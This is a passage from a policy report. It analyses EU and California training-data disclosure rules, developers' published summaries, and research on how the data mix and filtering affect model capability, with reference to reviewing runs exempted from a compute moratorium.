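Developers must also keep technical documentation, which can include details they would not publish. *Annex XI*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the type and origin of the data, the number of data points, their main characteristics, and how the developer obtained, selected and curated the data. It also lists measures to detect unsuitable sources and bias, and the computing resources used for training.

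The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns this list into a Model Documentation Form. The code is voluntary, and companies that sign it may record the same information in another format. The form marks each item for one or more of three groups of readers. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. National authorities mainly need the information to check high-risk products built on someone else's model. "Downstream" companies are those that want to build the model into their own systems. These are the fields that matter most for a data declaration:

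| Field | What the developer records | Intended readers |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Tick-boxes for web crawling, public datasets, private third-party datasets, user data, non-public synthetic data and other sources | All three |
| Acquisition and selection | How it obtained, chose and labelled the data, including the models and methods that generated synthetic data (300 words) | AI Office, national authorities |
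| Amount | Number of tokens, images or other units, separately for training, testing and validation | AI Office (two significant figures), national authorities (one) |
| Scope | Domains such as healthcare, science or law, plus regions and languages (200 words) | AI Office, national authorities |
| Curation | Cleaning, filtering and other processing (300 words) | All three |
| Unsuitable sources | Methods of detecting sources unsuitable for the model's intended uses (400 words) | AI Office, national authorities |
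| Bias | Methods of addressing identifiable biases in the data (200 words) | AI Office, national authorities |

The recommended word counts add up to 1,400 words, which is not much for a collection of several trillion tokens, but the answers can be much more precise than the public summary. For example, a developer that ticks "1 billion to 10 trillion tokens" in public might report 5.9 × 10¹² tokens to the AI Office.

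The AI Office can get the form only by sending a request that states its legal basis and purpose, and it may ask only for items strictly necessary for its tasks at the time. National authorities have to go through the AI Office. Both must keep the information confidential and protect it against cyberattacks. The AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

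Downstream companies, by contrast, should receive their share of the information without a formal request from a regulator. The European Commission's *Annex XII* legally requires that they be told at least the data's type, provenance and curation methods.

The form does not solve the problem of timing. Signatories commit to having it complete when they put a model on the market, and to keeping old versions for ten years after that. A developer will probably have most of the answers much earlier, so a regulator could require them before training without creating much new work, although the current rules do not require this.

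Article 53(2) creates another gap by exempting developers of open-source models from the technical documentation, unless the model has systemic risk. They must still publish the summary because, the European Commission explains, releasing a model does not necessarily reveal much about its data. For a run exempted from a moratorium, waiving the documentation would be backwards. Nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded, so the reviewer has more reason to ask for the confidential details.

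### How the documents would serve a reviewer

The company from earlier, which has an exemption for a model that summarises hospital records, would list both medical text and source code in its public summary if it trained on both, but the summary would look the same whatever the proportions. A reviewer might question the list but couldn't tell from it whether the data fits the purpose. The confidential form gives more detail, because its scope field names domains and its description of the training process can show what happens at each stage, but neither field requires percentages. The AI Office could ask for the domain mix if it needed it for its tasks, but a reviewer who has to decide before training would want the mix in the first filing.

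The public summary reveals very little about dangerous knowledge in the training data beyond the names of a few large sources. The form's field on unsuitable sources could reveal more because it is not limited to illegal content, so a developer could use it to describe a filter for hazardous biology. But suitability there depends on the model's intended uses. A vaccine-design model needs virology papers, so its developer could answer honestly without mentioning the most hazardous documents in the collection. A moratorium would need a separate question about material that could help someone cause mass harm, whether or not the model needs it.

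The difference between the two documents is greatest on capability. The best clue in the public summary is the name of any stronger model that generated training data. The form adds numbers that the AI Office can check against each other. It uses 7.3 × 10¹⁰ parameters, 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens and 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP as sample entries in three separate fields. Suppose one developer reported all three for the same model. The compute formula gives

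6 × (7.3 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is little more than a quarter of the reported compute. The developer might have gone over the data several times or run a large amount of reinforcement learning, and either would be worth asking about. The sample answer for the training process mentions the number of passes over the data, so the form itself might settle the first possibility.

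National authorities could not do this calculation with any precision, because they see the parameters only as a range, the tokens to one significant figure and the compute to the nearest power of ten. Even with the AI Office's figures, a reviewer could check only whether the developer's account of the run is consistent, not what the tokens are about. The 300 words on curation might reveal a data mix with a lot of mathematics and worked reasoning, but the form has no field for how much more capable this was likely to make the model.

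## What developers have disclosed under EU and California law

The EU's duty to publish a training data summary took effect on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it for another year. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) found no meaningful summary for OpenAI's GPT-5 family, Google's Gemini 3 line or Mistral's 3-series models. OpenAI and Google had published only very brief descriptions of their training data in their model cards, the information sheets that accompany a release. The number of summaries has since grown quickly, so there is now some evidence of how companies describe their training data when given a form to fill in.

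### The first five documents

For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller developers, and a file with a structure similar to the EU template in the online repository of Microsoft's Phi-4 model.

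The researchers turned the template into 242 checks, such as whether the developer gives its name and contact details. Each answer earned 1 point if it was sufficient, 0.5 if it was partly sufficient and 0 otherwise, with more weight given to the more important checks. They then calculated a transparency score, which reflects whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and a usefulness score, which reflects whether readers can find and understand the document.

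| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash, a Polish open project | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Microsoft's file for Phi-4 left out whole sections of the template. It answered one question about data sources by saying that the company follows the laws on personal information. Blankvoort and colleagues were unsure whether Microsoft meant the file as its EU summary. Phi-4 came out in December 2024, so Microsoft has until August 2027 to publish a proper summary.

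The scores measure how well a developer filled in the template, not how much a reviewer could learn. Bria trained its image model only on licensed data, which the template asks very little about, so it could earn an A for usefulness without disclosing much. The researchers also skipped checks that did not apply, so a developer that answered "no" to the questions about user data could score 100% for that section. Only 17 of the 242 checks concern data processing, which includes filtering, compared with 46 for scraped data.

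The researchers also did not have the training data to compare with the answers. Maynard notes in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that nobody audits the summaries, so readers must take the company's word when it answers "no" about user data or web crawling.

### Eighty summaries

Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, which keeps a public tracker of the summaries. The lab had found 39 by 7 August 2026, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* (2026) listed 80 summaries, 64 of them graded.

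Developers of open models have most of the highest grades. The only summary with an A+ for both transparency and usefulness is from the French company Pleias and covers its Baguettotron and Monad models. The summaries for Apertus and OpenLLM France's Luciole have grades nearly as high. Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI has a C or C+ for transparency and a C or D+ for usefulness. The summary for DeepSeek-V4, from one of the leading Chinese developers, has a D+ for both.

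Based on a preliminary analysis, the lab also lists 46 models that need a summary but do not appear to have one. Some of these cases are open to dispute. Google published one document for its Gemini 3 Pro family and names Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as a member, yet the lab counts that model as lacking a summary. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lab accepts that OpenAI might not owe a second summary if it built Sol on Luna, unless the two differ significantly.

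A moratorium could avoid this argument by requiring a separate data declaration for each training run rather than for each model name. Otherwise, a developer might get approval for one run and treat later training of related models as covered.

### What the leading laboratories disclosed

Four summaries show what the largest American developers chose to reveal: OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for the Gemini 3 Pro family, and xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026).

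| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large public datasets named | Common Crawl | Common Crawl | None | None |
| Websites crawled | Types of site | Types of site, plus endings such as ".com" | Sectors such as education and law | Types of site |
| Models that wrote synthetic data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, plus unnamed internal and third-party models | Types of model only, including some unreleased Anthropic models | "Gemini 3 family", and possibly internal models | "Grok" and internal models |
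| Removal of illegal content | May include keyword rules, classifiers and matching against known files | Filtering, scoring, moderation and blocking | May include filtering of pornographic, violent and child abuse material | Filtering, keyword rules and classifiers |

The companies describe their sources so generally that their answers are hard to tell apart. OpenAI and xAI use an identical sentence to describe the languages in their data. None of the four companies names a website it crawled, although the template requires a list of the top 10% of domains. As of August, the AI Accountability Lab had found no developer that provided one. It also complained that developers who name Common Crawl do not specify which version they used. The archive publishes a new snapshot periodically, so nobody can look up which pages a developer had without knowing the version.

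OpenAI says it collected its crawled data from roughly March 2013 to May 2026, but the company was founded in December 2015. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) gives a start date of about 2018 for that model. The earlier pages might come from someone else's crawl, or one of the dates could be a mistake. OpenAI also answers "no" to training on users' interactions with the model but "yes" to training on data from its other products, where it lists ChatGPT, so the first answer is misleading on its own.

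The synthetic data answers are more useful to a reviewer. According to OpenAI's two summaries, GPT-5.4 generated training data for GPT-5.5, and both then generated data for GPT-6 Astra. The company also gives the purposes of the data, which include reasoning, coding and following instructions. It does not give amounts or identify the third-party models, and its use of the word "including" means it may have used other models of its own.

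Anthropic does not name the models that generated its synthetic data, but it discloses that some of the data came from Anthropic models that are not on the market. This matters to a reviewer because an unreleased model could be more capable than any public model, and its data might pass on some of that ability. Anthropic does not disclose which abilities, or how much such data there was. Google's answer is circular because it lists the Gemini 3 family as the source of synthetic data for the Gemini 3 Pro family. Early members may have generated data for later ones, but a single document for the whole family cannot show the order.

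The tracker's grades reflect this difference. For transparency on synthetic and other data, AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026) gives OpenAI 93%, while AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives Anthropic 51%. OpenAI received its high score even though its section contains no quantities. Both companies score 90% for transparency on data processing, although Anthropic describes how it removes illegal content in only one sentence.

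The four summaries provide almost no useful information about hazardous knowledge. OpenAI and xAI mention filtering for "quality and safety" without defining safety. Google mentions violent and pornographic material as well as illegal content. None of the summaries states whether the developer removed legal but dangerous material, a question the template does not cover.

OpenAI's summaries for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are worded almost identically, apart from the dates, the model's name and the list of generating models. In both, OpenAI ticked the highest size band for text, images, audio and video. A reviewer who had tested GPT-5.5 and then read the GPT-6 Astra summary would have almost no basis for estimating how much stronger the new model was.

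### A fuller disclosure and its gap

Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, disclosed much more about its model SmolLM3. Its summary names and links to eight large public datasets, gives the total as 11 trillion tokens, and identifies two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, as sources of synthetic data. The summary lost marks for listing the Qwen models in the box for models that are not on the market, but readers can still find their names.

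The domain mix is in a separate article, Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025), which gives the shares for each stage of pre-training:

| Stage | Web text | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 8 trillion tokens | 85% | 12% | 3% |
| Next 2 trillion | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Last 1.1 trillion | 63% | 24% | 13% |

Mathematics makes up about 5% of the tokens across all of pre-training. A data declaration that required only one set of percentages would not show that share's increase from 3% to 13%, which the developer planned in order to improve the model's mathematical ability.

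According to the article, Hugging Face also trained SmolLM3 on 35 billion tokens of worked reasoning after pre-training, going through the data four times. The data included solutions generated by DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, taken from public datasets that other organisations had compiled. In its EU summary, Hugging Face mentions reasoning data from "selected large models" but does not name R1.

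This may be consistent with the template, whose synthetic data section covers only data created by the developer or on its behalf. A company could therefore distil a stronger model by training on an existing public dataset of its outputs, without naming that model in the section. A data declaration should require developers to name every model that generated a substantial part of the data, whoever ran it.

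### Why the size bands reveal little about capability

Maynard compared 11 models in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* and found that the developers of six reported more than 10 trillion tokens of text, the top band, and the developers of the other five reported between 1 billion and 10 trillion. No developer used the lowest band. The top band includes GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.5, but also SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face describes as competitive with other models of up to about 4 billion.

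The compute formula makes the problem clearer. For SmolLM3 it gives

6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹³) ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP,

or about a fifth of MIRI's proposed limit. Hugging Face needed 384 H100 chips for 24 days, which is a modest project by the standards of the leading laboratories. The larger Olmo 3 model took more than five times as much computation, but its 5.5 trillion pre-training tokens would put it in the middle band. Ranking these two runs by size band would put them in the wrong order.

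The bands fail because they measure only one of the two quantities in the formula. With 10 trillion training tokens, a model with 1 billion parameters takes 6 × 10²² FLOP to train, and one with 1 trillion parameters takes 6 × 10²⁵. The smaller run would be below the EU's rough threshold for a general-purpose model, and the larger one well above the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The public template has no field for the number of parameters, so a reader cannot tell these runs apart.

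Maynard points out that a model trained on 12 trillion tokens and one trained on 50 trillion both fall in the top band, which has no upper limit. Splitting that band would help only with the token count.

The yes-or-no questions about sources distinguish the models better. In Maynard's comparison, Meta, OpenAI and xAI answer "yes" to all six kinds of source: public, licensed, other private, crawled, user and synthetic data. Apertus used only public datasets, and Bria only licensed data. The answers give a reviewer some idea of whether a project is narrow or broad but, like the rest of the template, don't give proportions.

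### The EU starts to enforce the rules

According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the AI Office spent the first year helping developers comply and holding technical discussions with them. It sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, soon after its enforcement powers took effect.

Some of the requests concerned training data, mainly in relation to copyright. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026), the AI Office asked more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, said these requests went to developers that had not published the training data form or had not answered earlier informal questions about copyright.

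Virkkunen described a separate set of questions to some developers of the most advanced models, covering protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators and monitoring after release. Neither set, as she described it, asked what dangerous material was in the training data or how the developer expected the data to affect capability. Mätzler also reports extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. The office already asks about both copyright and safety, so it could ask the same companies a safety question about data, but its first requests do not seem to have done so.

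Companies must answer formal requests from the European Commission. If a company does not reply, the Commission can send another request and then impose a fine. It can also evaluate models and require specific changes. Fines for breaking the rules can reach 3% of a company's annual turnover.

The prospect of enforcement seems to have led developers to publish more summaries, but not fuller ones. The AI Accountability Lab's count doubled between early August and early December. In August the lab had found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, and by December it had also found summaries from DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance. Part of the increase may come from the lab searching more thoroughly or from developers releasing more models. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, published in September, has the same grades, C+ and D+, as its summary for GPT-5.5.

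### California's AB 2013

Since 1 January 2026, California's Generative Artificial Intelligence Training Data Transparency Act (AB 2013) has required developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets.

California's law lists 12 items for developers to disclose. Many resemble those in the EU template, such as the sources or owners of the datasets, the types of data, the collection period, and whether the data includes copyrighted works or personal information. Developers must also give the number of data points, which can be a general range, and state whether they used synthetic data, though they do not have to name the model that generated it.

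In two respects, AB 2013 comes closer than the EU template to what a reviewer of an exempted run would need. First, developers must describe how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose. The developer of a medical model, for example, would have to explain what the source code or general web text is for. Second, developers must describe any cleaning, processing or other modification of the data and the reason for it, whereas the EU template focuses on copyright and illegal content. A developer that removed hazardous biology papers would have an obvious place to report it. However, the law sets no minimum level of detail for either description, and OpenAI and Anthropic both responded with brief filings in January 2026.

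xAI chose to challenge the law and sued in federal court to block it. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, describes two constitutional arguments. The company claims that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets, in violation of the Fifth Amendment, which among other things prevents the government from taking private property without compensation. It also claims that the law compels it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. Sokhansanj considers the law modest on its face, and California had not enforced it when he wrote in January 2026.

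xAI's own behaviour in Europe complicates the trade secret argument. In July 2026, it published the EU summary for Grok 4.5, which covers many of the same subjects and apparently gives away very little. xAI could reply that it managed this only by being vague. California asks for the sources or owners of datasets, and an honest list of those could tell a rival which data was worth buying.

The trade secret argument is much weaker against a confidential declaration under a moratorium, provided the regulator could keep the sources secret. The declaration would also be a condition of permission for a training run that would otherwise be illegal, so a company that did not want to disclose its data could choose not to apply. This condition would probably be easier to defend than a duty to publish, although a US court might still have to decide how far the government can go in imposing it.

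### The case for brief answers

Developers have some good reasons besides protecting trade secrets to keep public summaries short. The European Commission calls the template a "common minimal baseline", so a company can argue that the law does not require a detailed inventory.

Parts of the template were also unclear. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported that developers did not know whether to calculate the top 10% of domains separately for text, images and other kinds of content, or how to measure how much content came from each site. Publishing a list of domains also carries a legal risk, because it could give other website owners evidence for claims like those in Reddit's 2025 lawsuit against Anthropic, which alleged that Anthropic scraped users' comments to train Claude.

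Critics say the disclosures fall short of even this modest standard. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) suggests that companies may be balancing good-faith compliance with a desire to reveal as little valuable information as possible. The AI Accountability Lab accuses most developers of treating disclosure as a formality to avoid real compliance. Some critics object to the rules themselves. Maynard reports that 38 organisations of creators and rights holders consider the EU's package too weak for them to exercise their rights.

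The high grades of open developers only partly support the critics. Hugging Face and the Swiss AI Initiative trained on public datasets, so they lost little by naming them. A company that has paid for private archives has more to protect, and the template allows it to omit most details about them.

Trade secrets could explain why nobody publishes a domain mix, and a list of domains could be imperfect because the ranking is uncertain. Neither reason justifies answering a request for domain names with ".com, .org, and .net". Confidentiality is also a weak excuse for not naming the released models that generated synthetic data, since OpenAI named three of its own.

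## Experiments on how the domain mix affects capability

The EU's size bands reveal little about what a model will be able to do, but a regulator could ask for an exact table of the percentage of training tokens from each kind of content. Three claims about the value of such a table are easily confused. The weakest is that the mix of data affects capability. A stronger claim is that developers can predict the effect by training small models on the same data. The strongest is that the effect can be predicted from the percentages without test runs or access to the data.

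Experiments strongly support the claim that the composition of training data affects capability. They support predicting that effect from test runs, with some reservations, and are evidence against predicting it from percentages alone.

### The recipe for Olmo 3

Ettinger and colleagues published the amount of every source in Olmo 3. Grouped by kind of content, the shares in the first two stages are:

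| Content | Pre-training (5.93 trillion tokens) | Mid-training (100 billion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| General and scientific web pages | 76.1% | 27.4% |
| Academic PDFs | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Code | 6.9% | 20.0% |
| Mathematics, including arXiv papers | 3.4% | 19.2% |
| Questions and answers | None | 13.9% |
| Worked reasoning | None | 8.3% |
| Instructions | None | 6.1% |
| Encyclopedias and textbooks | 0.04% | None |

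The share of mathematics rises more than fivefold and the share of code almost threefold. Hugging Face also raised both shares in SmolLM3's mix, after testing different ratios on 3-billion-parameter models trained on 50 billion to 100 billion tokens each.

Mid-training is so short that it hardly affects the totals. Across the two stages of Olmo 3, mathematics makes up only 3.7% of the tokens and question-and-answer data only 0.2%. But Ettinger and colleagues warn that data written as tasks, such as question-and-answer pairs, tends to have an outsized effect on test scores. A reviewer who skipped the smallest rows of the table could miss some of the most influential data.

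To choose the pre-training shares, the researchers trained many 30-million-parameter models on 3 billion tokens each, using a different mix for each model. They measured how much probability each model assigned to the correct answers on a set of tests, fitted formulas linking the shares to the results, and searched for the mix with the best predicted average. By the compute formula, each run takes about 5.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly a two-millionth of the compute used to pre-train the 32-billion-parameter model.

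The search favoured web pages about science, mathematics and software. When the researchers tested this mix on models with 1 billion parameters, it did worse than the web's natural proportions on only 13 of 54 tasks, and never by much.

### Changing only the data

To measure the effect of data, a controlled experiment keeps model design, size and training compute fixed. Comparing released models is a poor way to measure it because they differ in all three as well as in their data.

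In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) ran a large test of this kind. They fixed the training recipe at five levels of compute, assembled a pool of 240 trillion tokens of web text, and ran 416 experiments with different training sets. In one comparison of models with 7 billion parameters trained on about 280 billion tokens, changing the details of the filter that selected the web pages raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, from 35% to 44%. Guessing scores 25%, so the better filter nearly doubled the margin over chance. A table of domain shares would list 100% web text for all of these models.

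A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens of the project's best dataset scored 64% on MMLU, close to the 66% of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which was trained with 6.6 times as much compute. This comparison is less controlled, because Meta used its own training recipe as well as its own data. Still, if careful filtering accounted for even half of that factor, two runs just under a moratorium's FLOP limit could produce models with quite different capabilities.

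In *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025) varied how much of the training data came from each source, whereas the filtering experiments changed which pages went into a single category. They trained four models with 7 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens each, drawn from the same seven sources: two web collections, books, GitHub code, arXiv papers, Wikipedia and the question site StackExchange.

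| How the researchers set the shares | MMLU | BoolQ | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to each source's size | 25% | 51% | 71% | 79% |
| Equal shares | 30% | 46% | 70% | 78% |
| To predict all seven sources well on average | 32% | 60% | 72% | 79% |
| To predict OpenHermes, a small high-quality dataset, well | 37% | 67% | 72% | 79% |

On MMLU, models trained with the same compute on different mixes of the same sources scored anywhere from chance level to clearly above it. Scores on HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) barely changed. Scores varied most on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but it is an unreliable test. Ettinger and colleagues dropped it from their own test suite because models tend to switch between mostly answering yes and mostly answering no.

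The 12-point range on MMLU is probably too wide to be noise. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) repeated the training of 1-billion-parameter models from different random starting points, and scores on most tasks had a standard deviation of at most 2 points. Composition affects capability, but how much depends on the ability.

### A formula for the effect of the mix

Researchers have found that simple formulas, called data mixing laws, describe much of this effect. The formulas predict a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to each token that comes next.

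The law proposed by Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, is

Lᵢ = cᵢ + kᵢ × exp(tᵢ₁r₁ + tᵢ₂r₂ + … + tᵢₘrₘ)

where

- Lᵢ is the model's loss on text from domain i, such as code
- r₁ to rₘ are the shares of the m domains in the training data, which add up to 1
- cᵢ is the part of the loss that no change in the mix can remove
- kᵢ sets the size of the part that the mix can change
- tᵢⱼ measures how training on domain j affects the loss on domain i, with a negative number meaning that it helps.

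The shares are the only part of the right-hand side that a developer could copy from a table. Researchers have to find c, k and t by training models on several mixes and fitting the curve to the losses.

With only two domains, one share determines the other, so the law simplifies to Lᵢ = cᵢ + kᵢ × exp(tᵢᵢrᵢ). Ye and colleagues tested this version on ordinary web pages and GitHub code. They trained models with 70 million and 160 million parameters on five mixes that ranged from 25% to 75% code. The losses followed the curve closely.

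Suppose that test runs on a company's data gave c = 1.0, k = 1.5 and t = −3 for code, and c = 2.8, k = 0.6 and t = −2 for web text. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic works the same way with real ones. With 30% code, the loss on code is 1.0 + 1.5 × exp(−3 × 0.3) ≈ 1.61, and the loss on web text is 2.8 + 0.6 × exp(−2 × 0.7) ≈ 2.95. Other mixes give:

| Code share | Loss on code | Loss on web text |
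|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.11 | 2.90 |
| 30% | 1.61 | 2.95 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 3.02 |

Raising the share of code in the training data from 10% to 30% increases the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token of code from about 12% to 20%, and makes its web predictions only slightly worse. Going from 30% to 50% code improves code predictions by less and harms web predictions more.

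Suppose a second company also declares 30% code, but its code is full of near-identical files and the model learns less from it, so that t is −1.5. Its loss on code is 1.0 + 1.5 × exp(−1.5 × 0.3) ≈ 1.96, which is closer to the first company's loss with 10% code than to its loss with 30%. A reviewer who had only the two tables would see no difference between the companies. Even if the law is exactly right, the reviewer can't predict the loss from the shares alone, because c, k and t depend on the particular data and on the size and length of the run.

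Once researchers have fitted these numbers, the law predicts losses well at the scale of the test runs. In an experiment with code, books and web pages, Ye and colleagues fitted it to 24 mixes and predicted the losses for eight others. The average error was about 0.04 for code and less than 0.01 for books and web pages. Always guessing the middle of the range would have been wrong by 0.88 for code and by at least 0.10 for the other two.

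### From small runs to large ones

For an exempted run, the developer would need to predict the results of a much larger model than any it had tested. Ye and colleagues tried this by training models with up to 410 million parameters on 30 billion tokens and using the results to choose a mix for a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. With the chosen mix, the larger model needed 73% of the training steps to match the final result of the dataset's default mix.

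The same researchers found that the ranking of mixes can change as models grow. When they ranked 20 mixes at several model sizes, no more than 10 of them stayed in the same order. This is a problem for methods that assume the best mix for a small model is also the best for a large one. *RegMix*, an influential method, makes this assumption, according to the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026).

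One response is to include size in the formula. The simpler of two laws from Shukor and colleagues is

L = E + 1/(C₁h₁^γ₁ + … + Cₘhₘ^γₘ) + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here h₁ to hₘ are the shares, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the researchers fit everything else from test runs. The last two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. The researchers used language models with at most 1.4 billion parameters to predict the losses of models with 3 billion and 7 billion. The average error was 0.3% on one of the web collections, 1.2% on code and 4.5% on Wikipedia. They needed only 10 to 20 different mixes for a good fit.

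Their test runs used about 2.5 × 10²² FLOP in total, or four times the compute of one of the 7-billion-parameter models. Using that much compute would be easier to justify before a much larger run, such as one at MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, where it would be about 2.5% of the run's compute.

Newer work suggests that researchers have not settled on the right formula. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) proposes a law in which the effect of the mix depends on model size, because earlier laws extrapolate poorly to large models. It adds a second formula that converts loss into benchmark accuracy. The largest model tested had 55 billion parameters, of which about 1.2 billion are active for each token. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) presents another formula, whose recommended mixes beat those of four earlier methods in all four experimental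 settings. The paper's explanation is that domains share some basic skills but compete for a model's limited capacity to learn specialised ones.

Developers often need to know only which of two datasets is better, and Magnusson and colleagues measured how often small training runs predict this correctly. They trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets at 14 sizes. For each pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that did better in a small model also did better at 1 billion parameters. Results at 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better dataset about 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, using about 2% of the compute needed for the larger models. Eight methods that extrapolated from several model sizes were no more accurate for the same compute.

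How well small models predicted the ranking of datasets varied greatly between tests. Tiny models were enough to rank the datasets on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions. On two programming tests, small models were useful once the researchers measured the probability of the correct answer instead of counting right answers. On two mathematics tests, neither measure predicted which dataset would give the larger model more right answers. A reviewer worried about an advanced ability, such as planning a laboratory experiment, may face the same difficulty, because a small model may fail at the task whatever data it is trained on.

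The experiments are also much smaller than the runs that would need an exemption. The largest in *DataDecide* used about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a thousandth of MIRI's limit. Companies rely on small tests before large runs, but Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* says that promising results sometimes don't carry over.

Small test runs therefore give a developer useful evidence about its own data. A reviewer can use them to predict which of two plans will produce the stronger model more reliably than to judge whether either model would be too strong. A data declaration could still reasonably require the results, since careful developers will often have them before the main run starts.

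### What the percentages leave out

The *DataComp-LM* experiments show how much quality can vary within a category. Li and colleagues compared four well-known public datasets, and the best was RefinedWeb, which consists only of web pages. Two of the others, RedPajama and Dolma, add reputable sources such as Wikipedia, so a reviewer judging by the table of sources might well have ranked them above RefinedWeb. Using a better program to extract text from web pages, instead of Common Crawl's ready-made text, raised the average score on 22 tasks by at least 2.5 points.

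For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues sorted web pages into 24 topics and each topic into 20 quality levels. In one example, they dropped the bottom 40% of pages and used the top 5% seven times. A company that picked pages at random could declare the same share of web text, 76.1%, and get a weaker model.

Repetition has a similar effect. Olmo 3's main code collection contained 137 billion tokens, but the model trained on 409 billion tokens of code, so it saw the average file about three times. Another developer could reach the same total by repeating 20 billion tokens about 20 times. *LinMix* (2026) notes that repeating data brings diminishing returns after a few passes, so the second model would probably learn much less about code, even with the same percentage of code in its training data.

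Some repetition is accidental. Ettinger and colleagues found that 67% of the documents in their web collection were exact duplicates. A developer that left them in would have a larger dataset but not much more for the model to learn.

Shukor and colleagues' law doesn't account for repetition, since it assumes an endless supply of fresh text from every source. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) gives a formula that includes the amount of scarce data as well as its share of the mix, and that can be used to estimate how many times to repeat it. A reviewer could use such a formula only if the declaration gave the number of unique tokens in each category, not just the total used in training.

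The order of the data matters too. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a specialised data mix significantly improved an earlier Olmo model on many tests when the developers introduced it late in training. A single table for the whole run would not show when the mix was introduced, just as it would not show SmolLM3's rising share of mathematics.

The boundaries between categories are also unclear. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that "domain" has no clear definition, and they used the labels that came with their datasets. A programming tutorial on a website might count as web text or as code. Since the Olmo 3 developers favoured web pages about software, the 6.9% in the code row understates how much of the model's training data was about programming.

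A better form could address much of this with fields for shares by topic and training stage, the number of unique tokens in each category, and the number of passes over them. Quality is harder to report because it has no standard unit, and one company's quality score may be meaningless for another's data. The results of test runs would come closest to a common measure.

### What a reviewer can learn from the table

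A table of shares is most useful for judging a model's purpose. If the company with an exemption for a model that summarises hospital records declared 2 trillion tokens, 40% of them code, that would be 800 billion tokens of code, almost twice as much as in Olmo 3's pre-training. After further training, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 Think solved 91.5% of the problems in HumanEvalPlus, a set of short programming tasks. The reviewer could not predict the new model's score, but would have good reason to think that it could become good at programming.

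Some evidence counts against the company's likely defence that code improves general reasoning. When Ye and colleagues trained small models on five broad kinds of data, most kinds had little effect on one another, and code and mathematics made the models slightly worse at predicting prose. But they measured loss in small models, which is weak evidence about how well a large model reasons.

The reviewer could ask the company to test this with two training runs that use the same compute, one of them with most of the code replaced by medical text. If the model with less code summarised records just as well, the company would need another reason for the 40%. If it did worse, the company would have a legitimate reason to keep the code, though the resulting model would still be good at programming.

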